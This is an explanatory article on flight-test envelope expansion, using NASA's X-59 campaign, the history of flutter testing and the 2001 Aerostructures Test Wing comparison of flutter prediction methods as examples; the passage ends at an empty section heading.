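# Flight-test envelope expansion as incremental verification of new aircraft

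## How test crews open a flight envelope step by step

Envelope expansion is the stage of flight testing in which a crew takes a new aircraft from the few conditions judged safe for a first flight to the full range its designers intended. That range, called the flight envelope, covers the speeds, altitudes, loads and angles of attack (the angles between the wing or body and the oncoming air) at which the aircraft may fly. During testing, engineers also use the term for the smaller region that flights have already shown to be safe. The crew expands this region over a planned series of flights, comparing the aircraft's behavior with engineers' predictions before each step.

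NASA's X-59 went through much of this process in 2026. Lockheed Martin built the research jet to fly faster than sound with only a quiet thump heard on the ground instead of a sonic boom. It is designed to fly at Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound) at 55,000 feet.

### Limits that begin as calculations

Engineers often draw the envelope as a graph with airspeed along the bottom and load factor up the side. Load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 in level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees, when the pilot feels twice as heavy. The left boundary is a rising curve, because a wing can produce only so much lift at a given speed before it stalls. That maximum grows with the square of speed, so the highest load factor the wing can reach is (V/Vs)², where V is the aircraft's speed and Vs is its stalling speed in level flight. The wing can pull 4 g at twice the stalling speed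 and could pull 9 g at three times that speed. Most airframes can't bear 9 g, so a horizontal line cuts the curve off at the design limit load, the largest load the structure should meet in service. A vertical line on the right marks the top speed. The dangers beyond it are excessive air pressure, weakening controls and flutter, a vibration of the structure that takes energy from the airflow and can grow until the structure breaks. A shallower, upside-down version of the same shape below the axis covers negative loads, when the aircraft noses over and the pilot hangs in the straps.

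Before the first flight, all of these lines are calculations. The stall curve is based on wind-tunnel models, the load line is based on structural analysis and ground tests, and the speed line is based largely on computed flutter speeds. *X-59* (Brandon, 2024), a conference talk by NASA's chief engineer for that aircraft, illustrates the uncertainty in such calculations. The team based some error allowances on the scatter between repeated wind-tunnel runs. For others, including the effect of structural bending on aerodynamic forces, engineers relied on experience and let the value vary by as much as 50 per cent either way.

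The predictions also got worse as the models improved. Below the speed of sound, the X-59 is unstable in pitch. With the controls held fixed, a disturbance doubles in about 220 milliseconds, too fast for a pilot to catch, so a computer corrects it continuously. Two margins describe how much error that correction can tolerate. The gain margin is the factor by which the aircraft's real response to its controls can differ from the modelled one before the motion diverges. The phase margin is the extra delay the system can tolerate, expressed in degrees of a cycle. The customary minimums are 6 decibels (a factor of two) and 45 degrees, and the early design mostly met both. The margins shrank when the engineers modelled the structure, sensors, actuators and computing delays more accurately. Brandon's team proposed to accept 4.5 decibels (a factor of about 1.7) and 34 degrees, and backed the proposal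 with simulations that varied the errors at random, with a target of less than a 5 in 100,000 chance of instability.

### One test point, from prediction to clearance

Crews break the envelope into test points. Each is a planned condition, such as Mach 0.9 at 35,000 feet, at which the pilot flies a set manoeuvre while instruments record it. Before the flight, engineers predict how the aircraft will respond at that point, using a simulation that combines aerodynamic forces from wind-tunnel data with the behaviour of the structure and systems from ground tests. They can also connect the real aircraft to the simulation. NASA described a test in which a ground computer sent simulated flight signals to the parked X-59, with its engine off, and the aircraft moved its control surfaces as it would in the air.

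The crew then rehearses the mission. In *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, Hashii and Thompson, writing from the US Air Force and NASA test centres at Edwards in California, recommend a simulator session with the pilot and engineers who will carry it out, because a real pilot does not fly the perfect manoeuvre that most pre-flight calculations assume. They add that such simulators have traditionally lacked realistic structural responses, so a rehearsal probably teaches the crew more about handling than about loads.

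Before the flight, the team also sets the margins at which it will stop. For the X-59's control system, Brandon gave these as 3 decibels (a factor of about 1.4) and 22.5 degrees. They are deliberately lower than the accepted 4.5 decibels and 34 degrees, so that the crew can keep collecting the data it needs to correct the model if the measured margins are somewhat lower than hoped.

At each test point, the pilot disturbs the aircraft and the engineers watch how it settles. NASA listed several such manoeuvres for the X-59. In a "rollercoaster", the pilot pitches the nose up and down to measure aerodynamic forces and stability. A wings-level, nose-down push tests the pitch response and trim at one condition. Flutter excitation deliberately shakes the structure. The flight computer can also add a small mixture of oscillations to the control-surface commands, and a monitor in the control room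 uses the aircraft's response to estimate the gain and phase margins during the flight.

Telemetry, the measurements that the aircraft radios to the ground, lets engineers start comparing results with predictions immediately. On the X-59, the team uses what NASA (2026) calls a "real-time digital twin", which sets flight data beside simulated values. For example, suppose analysis predicts that the bending load at the wing root will be 40 per cent of its design limit in a 2 g pull-up, rising in proportion to 90 per cent at 4.5 g, but the strain gauges read 46 per cent at 2 g. If the measured load also rises in proportion, it will reach 69 per cent at 3 g instead of the predicted 60, which is tolerable, but 103.5 per cent at 4.5 g, which is over the limit.

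Before the crew goes further, someone has to explain the extra 6 points. A gauge may be faulty, the pilot may have pulled 2.3 g, or the wing may carry more of its lift near the tip than the model predicts. In the last case, the engineers correct the model and recalculate every later test point. Errors in the safe direction also need an explanation, because a model that was wrong at one speed is a poor guide to the next.

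The team decides whether to clear the next test point or hold only after analysing the data from the last one. Hashii and Thompson warn that analysis falls behind when a programme makes several flights a week or a day, and they advise fixed break points at which it must catch up before testing continues. The X-59 team first flew twice in one day on 30 April 2026, according to ASDNews' *NASA's X-59 Flight Tests Pick Up Speed with Two-Flight Days* (2026). In late May it reviewed its progress before attempting supersonic flight, according to NASA (2026).

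### Building up from the middle

Build-up means ordering the tests from least to most hazardous, so that each prepares for the next. A first flight starts well inside the predicted boundary, fast enough to stay clear of the stall and slow enough to put little strain on the structure, which leaves room for error in either direction. Hashii and Thompson describe the usual first-flight envelope as so small, and so well covered by analysis, that engineers normally don't need to monitor the structure. The X-59 flew at 230 mph and about 12,000 feet for its first 67 minutes in the air, with the landing gear down throughout, which NASA (2025) calls typical of experimental aircraft. Leaving the gear down removes the risk that it will fail to extend for landing. The pilot first flew with the wheels up on 3 April 2026, and NASA (2026) notes that test teams generally wait for an aircraft to meet performance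 benchmarks before they retract the gear.

The first takeoff is a large step that earlier flying can't break into smaller ones, but the steps after it can be small. Jim Less, the NASA test pilot who flew the second flight, spoke of "small, measured chunks" in a NASA article (2026). The plan for that flight began by repeating a condition from the first one. Mechanics had since removed and refitted the engine, the seat, part of the tail and more than 70 panels, and the team wanted to check that the aircraft still behaved the same way before trying anything new.

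Test crews treat speed as two axes, dynamic pressure and Mach number. Dynamic pressure, which is half the air's density times the square of the speed, determines how hard the air pushes on the structure, and so governs loads and much of flutter. Shock waves, and the changes in balance that come with them, depend on Mach number. Because air thins with height, a crew can reach a high Mach number at altitude with modest dynamic pressure, then later bring the aircraft down into denser air. Height also gives the pilot time to recover or eject. The X-59 went high early in its testing. NASA (2026) reported it at 32,000 feet on 7 April and at 43,000 feet, nearly at the speed of sound, within the following week. By the end of the month the pilots were back at lower speeds and altitudes, flying with the gear both up and down, as NASA's *Going Low and Slow in Testing* (2026) describes.

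The crew increases the load in steps, each a larger fraction of the design limit. Hashii and Thompson suggest pausing after 80 per cent to review the results before going to 100.

Angle of attack is harder to open this way because the aircraft's behaviour can change sharply near the stall. For the X-59, charts in Brandon's talk show pitch instability worsening above about 12 degrees. Far enough beyond the permitted angle, it can lead to departure, the loss of controlled flight. A limiter in the flight computer therefore runs alongside the normal control program, and the computer uses whichever command is more nose-down. For testing, the team can adjust the limits on angle of attack, load, roll rate and sideslip (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from one side), so it can open these axes in steps, as it does speed. Brandon still rules out large push-pull manoeuvres in flight, although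 the limiter had proved generally robust in tests.

### The control room, the chase aircraft and the call to stop

During a high-risk flight, engineers in a control room on the ground each follow the data for one subject, such as loads or flight controls, while a test conductor talks to the pilot. The X-59's instruments gather about 60 data streams and more than 20,000 parameters, according to *Safety systems at the core of NASA's future supersonic flights in X-59* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025). That is far more than anyone could follow from the cockpit. According to Hashii and Thompson, the people in the room must keep the test inside its safety limits and use the incoming data to predict the next point. Pilot skill also matters, because a pilot who misses the test condition has to repeat the manoeuvre, and many repeats bring fatigue, frustration and a greater risk of overloading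 the aircraft.

A chase aircraft flies alongside the test aircraft. Its crew can see a fluid leak, a loose panel or a half-closed gear door that no sensor covers. They can also watch for other traffic, which matters for the X-59 because it has cameras and a screen in place of a forward window. An F/A-18 accompanied the X-59 on its first flight, as FlightGlobal (2025) reported, and NASA used a chase aircraft on all of its first 25 flights. However, the F-15 that keeps up with the X-59 at supersonic speed makes its own boom, and GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026) points out that a listener on the ground could not reliably tell which aircraft had made the noise.

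Anyone in the air or in the control room who sees a limit passed or loses track of what is happening can call "knock it off" on the radio. The pilot then stops the manoeuvre and returns to a safe, known condition, usually wings level at a moderate speed, before anyone discusses what happened.

The X-59's second flight, on 20 March 2026, ended early with a call to return to base. Several minutes after take-off, Less saw a system warning in the cockpit, and he landed nine minutes into the flight. NASA (2026) later traced the false warning to wrongly installed instrumentation. According to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Second Flight Ends Early After In-Flight Warning*, NASA officials still called the decision correct. That seems right, since a pilot cannot safely find out in the air whether a warning is false. The aircraft flew again six days later.

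### The X-59's published steps

NASA has published milestones for the X-59 but few individual test points, so the record shows how far the envelope extended on particular dates but little about the steps in between. Aviation Week's *NASA's X-59 Returns To Flight After False Positive Cockpit Warning* (2026) took its figures for the third and fourth flights from the tracking site FlightAware. Such sites track ground speed, which differs from the airspeed on a test card because of wind and altitude.

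The X-59's largest published jump in Mach number came in June. *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time* (Hatfield, 2026) announced the first supersonic flight on 5 June, and FOX Weather's *NASA's experimental aircraft flies supersonic for the first time* gave its speed as about Mach 1.1. One week later the aircraft reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the condition for which Lockheed Martin had designed it (NASA, 2026). The crew kept dynamic pressure roughly constant across this jump. Using standard-atmosphere values, it was about 280 pounds per square foot at Mach 1.1 and 43,400 feet, and about 260 at Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet.

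| Date | Highest speed | Highest altitude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 (flight 1) | 230 mph | 12,000 ft | NASA |
| 20 March 2026 (flight 2) | ended after 9 minutes | not given | NASA |
| 26 March (flight 3) | 290 knots (334 mph) over the ground | above 13,000 ft | Aviation Week |
| 27 March (flight 4) | 334 knots (384 mph) over the ground | 20,000 ft | Aviation Week |
| 3 April | about 460 mph | 20,000 ft | NASA |
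| 7 April | not given | 32,000 ft | NASA |
| 10 and 14 April (flights 8 and 9) | Mach 0.95 (627 mph) | 43,000 ft | NASA |
| 30 April (flights 11 and 12) | Mach 0.95 | 43,000 ft | ASDNews |
| 5 June | Mach 1.1 (713 mph) | 43,400 ft | FOX Weather |
| 12 June | Mach 1.4 (924 mph) | 55,000 ft | NASA |
| 21 August (flight 25) | Mach 1.2 | 49,000 ft | NASA |

The plan goes somewhat beyond the design condition, to leave a margin around it. In spring, Aviation Week gave the target as Mach 1.5 and 60,000 feet; by late May, NASA was talking about Mach 1.6. After June, though, much of the work was inside the boundary, at the low speeds and altitudes that the early flights had skipped.

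NASA reported in August that flying qualities, stability margins and loads had all matched the simulations closely, and that no unexpected instability or vibration had appeared. This public summary comes from the organisation running the tests and gives no figures, so a reader cannot tell whether "closely" means 2 per cent or 20. NASA also mentioned minor changes to the control software during the tests, and nuisance alerts that the aircraft's systems had treated as caution warnings. It took ownership of the aircraft from Lockheed Martin on 18 November 2026, after an acceptance review.

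### What has to be true for small steps to protect the crew

Small steps protect a crew only if danger grows gradually, if it gives a measurable warning, and if the pilot can escape it by slowing down. Aircraft often meet all three conditions, which is why the method often works.

If the load on a wing rises smoothly with speed and g, a measurement at 80 per cent of the limit is good evidence about the load at 100 per cent. If something changes abruptly between two test points, for example because a shock wave forms or the flow separates from a surface, a smooth curve through the earlier points is misleading. Smaller steps then help only by making the crew more likely to meet the change close to where it begins. Hashii and Thompson surveyed 26 serious flight-test accidents and found that none with a structural cause happened within an aircraft's first 40 flights. This fits their view that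 structural risk rises towards the edges of the envelope, where margins are thin and manoeuvres difficult, but the sample is small and can't give an accident rate without a count of all the flights made at each stage. The structural accidents also happened despite many earlier flights. The two engineers suspect that training is partly responsible, because teams prepare intensively for a first flight, while people who join later for the harder tests get less preparation.

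Brandon's case for flying the X-59 with reduced margins relied on a "reasonable expectation" that large errors in the model would show up before the control system lost control of the aircraft. A disturbance that doubles in 220 milliseconds leaves nobody in a control room time to react once the divergence has begun, so the warning has to come from a shrinking margin at an earlier, stable point. However, the margin may be an imperfect gauge. Brandon reported, as an "interesting result", that the probability of instability in the simulations did not correlate with the gain and phase margins, though the talk does not explain why. This result weakens the case for treating a healthy margin as proof that the aircraft is far from instability, and it is a good reason for the other checks the team kept up, such as asking the pilot throughout how the aircraft handled.

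Slowing down is a good way to escape flutter and overload, because dynamic pressure falls with the square of speed. A 10 per cent loss of speed cuts the pressure by 19 per cent. Slowing down does not help in a stall, or with pitch stability on the X-59. That aircraft is close to neutral in pitch at its supersonic design speed and most unstable on the approach to landing. The crew therefore had to fly it in its least stable condition at the end of the first flight, with only ground tests, calculation and an hour of flying to rely on. If a stabilator, the main pitch control, fails, Brandon advises keeping the speed up.

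## Flutter clearance from the Junkers Ju 90 loss of 1938 to current practice

Slowing down stops flutter only if the structure survives until the speed has fallen. If a wing vibrates ten times a second and the airflow makes each swing 17 per cent larger than the last, the swings are almost five times as large after one second. Engineers therefore estimate the flutter speed by measuring how quickly vibrations die away at lower speeds. Fast aircraft are the most prone to flutter, but Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, mentions cases at 55 mph on home-built aeroplanes.

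### How a wing takes energy from the air

A wing can vibrate by bending, which moves its tip up and down, or by twisting, which moves its leading edge up and down. Each of these natural patterns, or modes, has its own frequency. On the ground, both kinds of vibration soon die away, mostly through friction inside the structure.

In flight, twisting changes the wing's angle of attack and therefore its lift. If the leading edge is up while the wing is rising, the extra lift pushes the wing further up. Half a cycle later, the wing is falling with its leading edge down, and the reduced lift helps it fall, so the air adds energy on both strokes. This requires the twist to lead the bending, and the energy gain is greatest when it leads by a quarter of a cycle. If the twist instead peaks when the wingtip reaches the top of its travel, the air removes on the way down the energy it added on the way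 up.

Well below the flutter speed, the two modes have different frequencies and can't keep the timing that flutter requires. As speed rises, the air forces shift both frequencies and may draw them together until the wing bends and twists in a single motion. In *The Question of Spontaneous Wing Oscillations*, the Junkers engineer von Schlippe (1936) reported tests of a model wing that bent at 8.5 cycles a second, twisted at 13.3 and fluttered at 10.7.

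The air also resists the vibration. A wing rising at speed w through an airflow of speed V meets the air at an angle smaller by about w/V, which reduces its lift. Lift at a given angle grows as V², so this resisting force grows as V² × w/V, or V × w, while the lift from a twist angle θ grows as V² × θ. At low speeds the air therefore mostly damps the wing, and von Schlippe's calculated vibrations shrank at first as speed rose. At higher speeds the energy supplied by the twist lift grows to match the energy lost to damping. Flutter begins at the speed where net damping reaches zero and each swing is as large as the one before.

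Other moving parts can take the place of the twisting wing in flutter. In the first recorded case, on a Handley Page O/400 bomber in 1916, the fuselage twisted while the independent left and right elevators swung in opposite directions. Engineers cured it by joining the elevators with a tube. An aileron can similarly add energy to the motion of a bending wing. On propeller aircraft, the gyroscopic motion of the propellers can also contribute, which engineers call whirl flutter.

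### Von Schlippe's curve and the Ju 90

Until the mid-1930s, the usual flutter test was to fly an aircraft to its maximum speed and see whether it fluttered. German engineers could first shake the aircraft on the ground and calculate a critical speed from its frequencies, but von Schlippe had little confidence in the result. The formula contained an empirical factor that ranged from 0.89 to 1.15 for wings, which could change the calculated speed by almost 30 per cent. The rules allowed for this by limiting an aircraft to 75 per cent of that speed. Many fast new designs couldn't comply, so their crews had to prove them by flying at 1.5 times their level-flight speed. This was a dangerous test and a poor experiment, because the structure may show no vibration until it reaches the speed that destroys it.

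Von Schlippe borrowed his alternative from the testing of struts. A perfectly straight strut under a perfectly central load stays straight until it buckles, but if the load is slightly off-centre, the strut bends a little from the start and then increasingly fast as the load approaches the buckling value. By plotting the bending against the load and estimating where the curve would become vertical, an engineer can find the buckling load to within a few per cent without breaking the strut.

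On an aircraft, a spinning off-centre weight provides the shaking force. At each airspeed, the crew runs the weight through a range of frequencies and records the largest response. If the force stays the same, this peak response is roughly inversely proportional to damping, so it climbs towards infinity as damping falls to zero at the flutter speed. From the rising curve for a 60-centimetre model wing, von Schlippe estimated a critical speed of 24 metres per second, and flutter did begin at that speed.

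He then moved the exciter from the front of the wing to the trailing edge, and the test failed. The traces were jerky, and the forced vibration never became dominant. He reasoned that pushing at the trailing edge makes that edge lead the motion, and that a wing moving this way loses energy to the air, so the exciter was suppressing the vibration it was meant to reveal.

Junkers ran a flight test in a Ju 86 sooner than von Schlippe would have liked, because of "certain circumstances" that he did not explain. The spinning weight was in the tail, and a thin wire connected the rudder to a recorder in the observer's seat. Without balance weights on the rudders, the curve indicated flutter at a speed where an earlier crew had encountered it by accident. With the balance weights on, the crew flew to 400 km/h and found no steady rise in the curve.

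The method worked on several German aircraft until a Ju 90, a four-engined airliner, fluttered and crashed during tests in 1938. This was probably the first prototype. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Junkers Ju-90V1 D-AALU, Monday 7 February 1938* records that the prototype broke up during over-speed tests from Dessau, killing one engineer, and that the pilot and another engineer escaped by parachute.

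Kehoe writes that the probable causes were inadequate equipment for exciting the structure and unsatisfactory measurement and recording of its response. His source is a history of flutter testing written in 1958, twenty years after the crash, so the explanation carries less weight than an accident finding. It fits what von Schlippe had already seen in the wind tunnel. The curve warns of flutter only if the exciter reaches the mode that is about to become unstable. If the exciter is weak or in the wrong place, the curve can stay flat up to the flutter speed. Von Schlippe had also advised using recorders that the crew could read during the test, so that they could act on a warning before landing.

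American engineers tried the same technique in the 1940s. In a November 1941 test of a Cessna AT-8, the response rose so steeply that, in Kehoe's judgement, the crew avoided destructive flutter "by the narrowest of margins".

### Shaking the structure hard enough

In the 1950s a crew investigating a vertical fin applied sharp rudder pulses at successive speeds. They then fired thrusters, small single-shot rockets that burn for about a fiftieth of a second. The thrusters set off flutter 5 knots below a speed at which the aircraft had already taken rudder pulses without incident. According to Stringham and Lenk (1958), in *Flight Flutter Testing Using Pulse Techniques*, after such an incident it became routine to use both pulses and explosive charges as speed increased.

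The crew had flown faster than the flutter speed and returned with data that looked fine. The simplest theory doesn't allow for this, because above the flutter speed any disturbance should grow, however small. But a pilot's kick is slow, and Kehoe puts its useful limit at around 10 cycles a second, so the pulses may have barely excited the critical mode. Friction may also have held small motions in check until a harder blow overcame it.

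Something similar happened to the Transavia PL12, an Australian agricultural aircraft, in 1986. Its crew relied on control pulses and natural turbulence to test for flutter, and saw none. On a later flight, rough weather shook the aircraft harder than the test had, and the rudder and tail boom oscillated violently.

When modes do respond, weak excitation makes their damping estimates scatter widely and tend to come out lower than the true values, which errs on the safe side. A mode that doesn't respond is more dangerous because it yields no estimate. When NASA compared methods on an F-16XL fighter, a vane on the wing excited all the structural modes, while light-to-moderate turbulence excited only one of them well. On the B-58 bomber, engineers had found that they needed at least three to four times the excitation that turbulence supplied.

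Vanes are now a common way to excite the structure. A small fixed aerofoil carries a rotating slotted cylinder at its trailing edge, which deflects the air alternately up and down at a frequency the crew selects. The version on the F-16XL weighed about 10 pounds. The Fokker 50 team also bought an exciter of this type because stick raps and turbulence often fail to give accurate damping for the critical modes, as AGARD's *Advanced Aeroservoelastic Testing and Data Analysis* (1995) reports.

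### Clearing a modern aircraft

Dave Staples, who directs flutter tests at Textron Aviation, described the current sequence in a talk on the Cessna 408 SkyCourier, a twin-turboprop aircraft with strut-braced wings. The sequence begins years before flight with a fairly simple computer model. Engineers represent the wings, fuselage and control surfaces as beams with given mass and stiffness, add the air forces, and calculate how the frequency and damping of each vibration mode change with speed.

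Each calculation covers one configuration at one altitude, and certification alone took about 1,700 of them. About two-thirds of the analysis report deals with failures, such as a disconnected tab rod, a fatigue crack or a wing tank that doesn't feed. The engineers also check whether the aircraft would still be safe if their figure for wing stiffness were wrong by 20 per cent. The sensitive quantities can be small. Staples says that 15 ounces in an elevator tab "changes my life", though he is indifferent to 500 pounds of extra load in the cabin.

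A ground vibration test then checks the model. Electromagnetic shakers vibrate the parked aircraft while accelerometers (330 on the SkyCourier) record how each part moves. A mode's frequency is proportional to √(k/m), where k is stiffness and m is mass. The engineers know the mass to about 1 per cent because they can weigh the parts, so they can calculate the stiffness from the measured frequency. One SkyCourier mode had a measured frequency of 9.4 cycles a second and a predicted frequency of 9.9. If the mass was right, the real stiffness was (9.4/9.9)², or 90 per cent, of the value in the model. Staples checks whether the measured and predicted frequencies of the lowest modes agree within 5 per cent, and his team adjusts the model where it is inaccurate.

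Staples warns against taking a good ground test as permission to fly fast. A hangar has no airflow, so nothing can flutter there, and the decision to fly at high speed rests on the corrected model.

Flight tests follow the build-up described earlier, starting at high altitude. Kehoe (1988) points out in *Aircraft Flight Flutter Testing at the NASA Ames-Dryden Flight Research Facility* that although this is the safest place to start, it gives the poorest data to teams that depend on turbulence, because the air there is usually smooth.

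At each test point the crew excites the structure and engineers on the ground estimate the damping. The oldest method is to compare the size of successive swings. If each is 80 per cent as large as the last, the damping coefficient g is ln(1/0.8)/π, or about 0.07. A computer can also plot the response against frequency and divide the width of a peak, measured at half its power, by its central frequency. A narrow peak means little damping is left. In 1988 NASA's engineers needed about 30 seconds per channel of data for this, so they analysed the two most informative channels during the flight and the others afterwards. The test director released the aircraft to the next speed only when the damping values and their trend were satisfactory.

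Tests of a KC-135 tanker with winglets show the procedure working. Two modes, at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles a second, began to couple as speed increased. Their damping fell from one test point to the next until the team judged it unsafe to continue and stopped.

No programme can fly every configuration it analyses. The SkyCourier team completed its flutter tests in three flights, covering the aircraft with and without de-icing boots. Staples wanted those flights to show that the model was "rationally conservative", meaning that it predicted less damping than the aircraft had. The team could then rely on the model's predictions for the configurations it did not fly.

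### The margin beyond dive speed

Designers set a design dive speed, well above the highest speed allowed in service, as the structure's outer limit. Civil rules require a further margin against flutter. For airliners and other transport aircraft, the US rule 14 CFR 25.629 requires stability throughout the dive envelope enlarged by 15 per cent in equivalent airspeed (the sea-level speed that gives the same dynamic pressure), which raises dynamic pressure by 32 per cent. For smaller aircraft such as the SkyCourier, Staples gives the margin as 20 per cent, or 44 per cent in dynamic pressure. Part 23, the US code for these aircraft, now has only a few lines on flutter and leaves the detail to industry standards that closely resemble the older text.

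Crews fly only up to the dive speed and have to show that damping does not drop sharply as they approach it. Engineers check the margin beyond it by calculation. The SkyCourier model predicted several instabilities beyond the dive speed, but Staples counted them as compliant because they were still weaker than 3 per cent on the damping scale at 1.2 times that speed. Flutter calculations commonly leave out friction within the structure, which engineers assume can absorb an instability of about that strength.

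### Why the test is still dangerous

Kehoe's history, written sixty years after von Schlippe's first tests, gives three reasons why flutter testing remained hazardous despite far better equipment. Crews still have to fly close to the flutter speed before they can detect the approach of flutter. Damping measured at safe speeds doesn't accurately predict damping at higher speeds, a weakness that NASA later studied with a purpose-built test wing. And an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots.

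The KC-135 crew had enough warning mainly because the damping fell gradually. Kehoe doubted that the same techniques would catch a sudden drop between two test points. He thought the acceleration from one point to the next was the most critical part of the test, because engineers then had no damping figures and relied on raw traces and experience. He wanted computers to estimate damping continuously. Computing has improved greatly since 1995, but the SkyCourier's control room still had about three flutter engineers watching strip charts.

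The SkyCourier is also an easy case. Staples called its flutter test the easiest of his career, which he attributed to the aircraft's low speed, less than half the speed of sound. Near the speed of sound, shock waves can make a control surface buzz, a vibration he says his team cannot predict. Jets also have to dive more steeply to reach their test speeds. The SkyCourier descended at up to about 8,000 feet a minute, while the jets he had tested approached 30,000. NASA usually took data within 1,000 feet above or below the planned altitude. An aircraft crosses that 2,000-foot band in 15 seconds at the SkyCourier's rate of descent, but in 4 seconds at the jets' rate, which is about long enough to shake the structure at one frequency.

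## Predicting flutter from safe speeds: the Aerostructures Test Wing, 2001

In April 2001, NASA flew a small wing closer and closer to flutter to find out how well engineers could predict the flutter speed from slower, safer flights. The team hoped to stop just short of flutter, but the wing reached it on the last flight. Such predictions usually extend a trend measured at speeds below the onset of flutter, as von Schlippe did with his curves. By 2001, engineers had several methods for this, all of which had worked on simple test cases. Flight tests offered little evidence of their accuracy, because most crews stop well short of flutter and never learn the actual flutter speed.

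### A wing built to break

The Aerostructures Test Wing had a span of 18 inches and weighed 2.66 pounds. NASA mounted it on a fixture under the fuselage of an F-15, a fighter that could comfortably fly at the wing's expected flutter speed. The wing was made of fibreglass, carbon fibre and rigid foam, with no large metal parts, so that debris would not damage the F-15. A hollow tube at the wingtip held powdered tungsten. The team could raise or lower the flutter speed by changing this weight.

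Six piezoelectric patches, which change length slightly under a voltage, shook the wing, and three accelerometers in the tube recorded its response. On the ground, the wing bent at 14 cycles a second and twisted at 22. At each test point in flight, the engineers recorded 30 seconds of response to natural turbulence, then swept the patches' vibration from 5 to 35 cycles a second over a minute. They ordered the test points by increasing dynamic pressure.

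Published accounts differ on the number of flights. Lind's *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (2003) reports four, with 21 test points between Mach 0.50 and 0.83 and between 10,000 and 20,000 feet. One article in NASA Tech Briefs (2003) gives five flights in April 2001, and another gives four. The project team's own account, *A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer* by Lind, Voracek and colleagues, describes a check flight in March, with the tungsten arranged to keep the flutter speed higher than the aircraft would fly, followed by four flights in April with the wing in its final form. The article that gives five probably counts the March check flight as an April one.

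On the last flight, the crew took data at 445 knots (all speeds in knots for this wing are equivalent airspeeds) and then accelerated very slowly. Flutter began near Mach 0.83 at 10,000 feet, or about 460 knots. The people in the control room knew that flutter was close and had hoped to save the wing, but the wing broke about two seconds after flutter became visible, roughly the time it took to say the abort call. The tube and the outer part of the wing fell away without hitting the F-15. The team estimated that about 20 per cent of the wing was lost, while Tech Briefs reported 30 per cent.

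### Five methods of prediction

Lind used the data to compare five methods. The simplest and most common is damping extrapolation. Engineers measure the damping ratio ζ of the critical mode (half the coefficient g used earlier) at several airspeeds V and fit a quadratic:

ζ = a₀ + a₁V + a₂V²

The predicted flutter speed is the largest V at which ζ is zero. The fit has three unknown coefficients, so it needs at least three good measurements.

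Zimmerman and Weissenburger published a second method in 1964, for flutter that involves two modes. Each mode has a frequency ω and a growth rate β, which is negative while the vibration is dying away. From a standard mathematical test for stability, they derived a single number, the flutter margin:

F = [(ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₂² − β₁²)/2]² + 4β₁β₂[(ω₂² + ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₂ + β₁)/2)²] − [((β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁)) × (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₂ + β₁)/2)²]²

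F is positive while both vibrations decay and reaches zero when either β does. Engineers fit F as a quadratic in dynamic pressure and find where the curve crosses zero. When damping is light and the frequencies are well apart, F is close to (ω₂² − ω₁²)² × β₁β₂/(β₁ + β₂)². The formula is useful because most of the change in F can come from the gap between the two frequencies, which are much easier to measure than damping. If the frequencies steadily converge, F can fall steadily even while the damping stays flat.

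The envelope function predicts flutter without estimating damping. After a sharp tap, engineers draw a curve that bounds the vibration and find the time at which the area under it balances. If the vibration dies away quickly, this time comes early. At flutter the vibration keeps a constant size, so the time falls in the middle of the recording. Engineers plot the inverse of this time against airspeed and extend the curve to the value that corresponds to flutter.

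The autoregressive method needs only natural turbulence. A computer fits a formula that calculates each vibration sample from the few before it plus random noise. The formula's coefficients give another margin that reaches zero at flutter. This method was the hardest of the five to apply to the test wing. The turbulence data were extremely noisy, and the fitted formula sometimes contained three vibration modes when the theory allowed for two, so Lind had to pick the two closest to the measured frequencies.

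The fifth method, the flutterometer, uses a theoretical model as well as flight data. Lind and Brenner introduced it in *Flutterometer* (2000) as a program to run during a test. At each test point, it compares the model's response with the measured one and widens the allowed errors in stiffness, damping and air forces until the range of possible responses includes the measurement. It then calculates a worst-case flutter speed, the lowest for any wing within that range. The method still needs a usable model, and the team's first one was poor. Tiny changes in mass caused very large changes in the model's flutter speed, and it could not match the measured frequencies and vibration shapes at the same time. The team replaced it with a model built partly from the ground vibration test.

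### Predictions at each Mach number

Lind first analysed each Mach number separately, as the methods' theory assumes, using test points at three altitudes. The table gives the predicted flutter speeds in feet per second, with the difference from the reference speed in brackets. A plus sign marks an error on the unsafe side, because the crew would overestimate its margin below the flutter speed. "None" means that the fitted curve gave an imaginary or negative speed.

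| Mach | Damping extrapolation | Zimmerman–Weissenburger | Envelope function | Autoregressive model | Flutterometer | Reference speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 (+4) | none | 732 (+72) | 591 (−69) | 652 (−8) | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 (−48) | none | 696 (−9) | 715 (+10) | 697 (−8) | 705 |
| 0.65 | none | none | none | 2,867 (+2,118) | 741 (−8) | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 (−11) | none | none | 751 (−40) | 782 (−9) | 791 |
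| 0.75 | none | 843 (+11) | 837 (+5) | 806 (−26) | 821 (−11) | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 (+11) | 870 (−1) | 884 (+13) | 886 (+15) | 852 (−19) | 871 |

The four methods that rely on flight data alone predicted 16 flutter speeds, nine of them too high, and produced no prediction in eight other cases. The flutterometer predicted a speed every time, and its predictions were always slightly low.

Lind calls the reference speeds "true", but the wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8. The other five reference speeds come from a model and from assumptions about how the wing would have behaved. The flutterometer's steady error of 8 to 11 feet per second is therefore weaker evidence of its accuracy, since it may partly reflect agreement between two calculations that share a model.

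The errors at Mach 0.80 are also larger than they seem. At a fixed Mach number, true airspeed depends only on air temperature, so it changes little with altitude, while air density changes a lot. In a standard atmosphere, the reference speed of 871 feet per second corresponds to an altitude of about 7,100 feet, and the damping method's 882 feet per second to about 3,600 feet. An error of 1.3 per cent in true airspeed therefore means an error of 3,500 feet in altitude, or about 30 knots of equivalent airspeed. The same conversion puts the reference conditions for Mach 0.70 and below under sea level, so no flight could have checked them.

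### No sign of flutter until 350 knots

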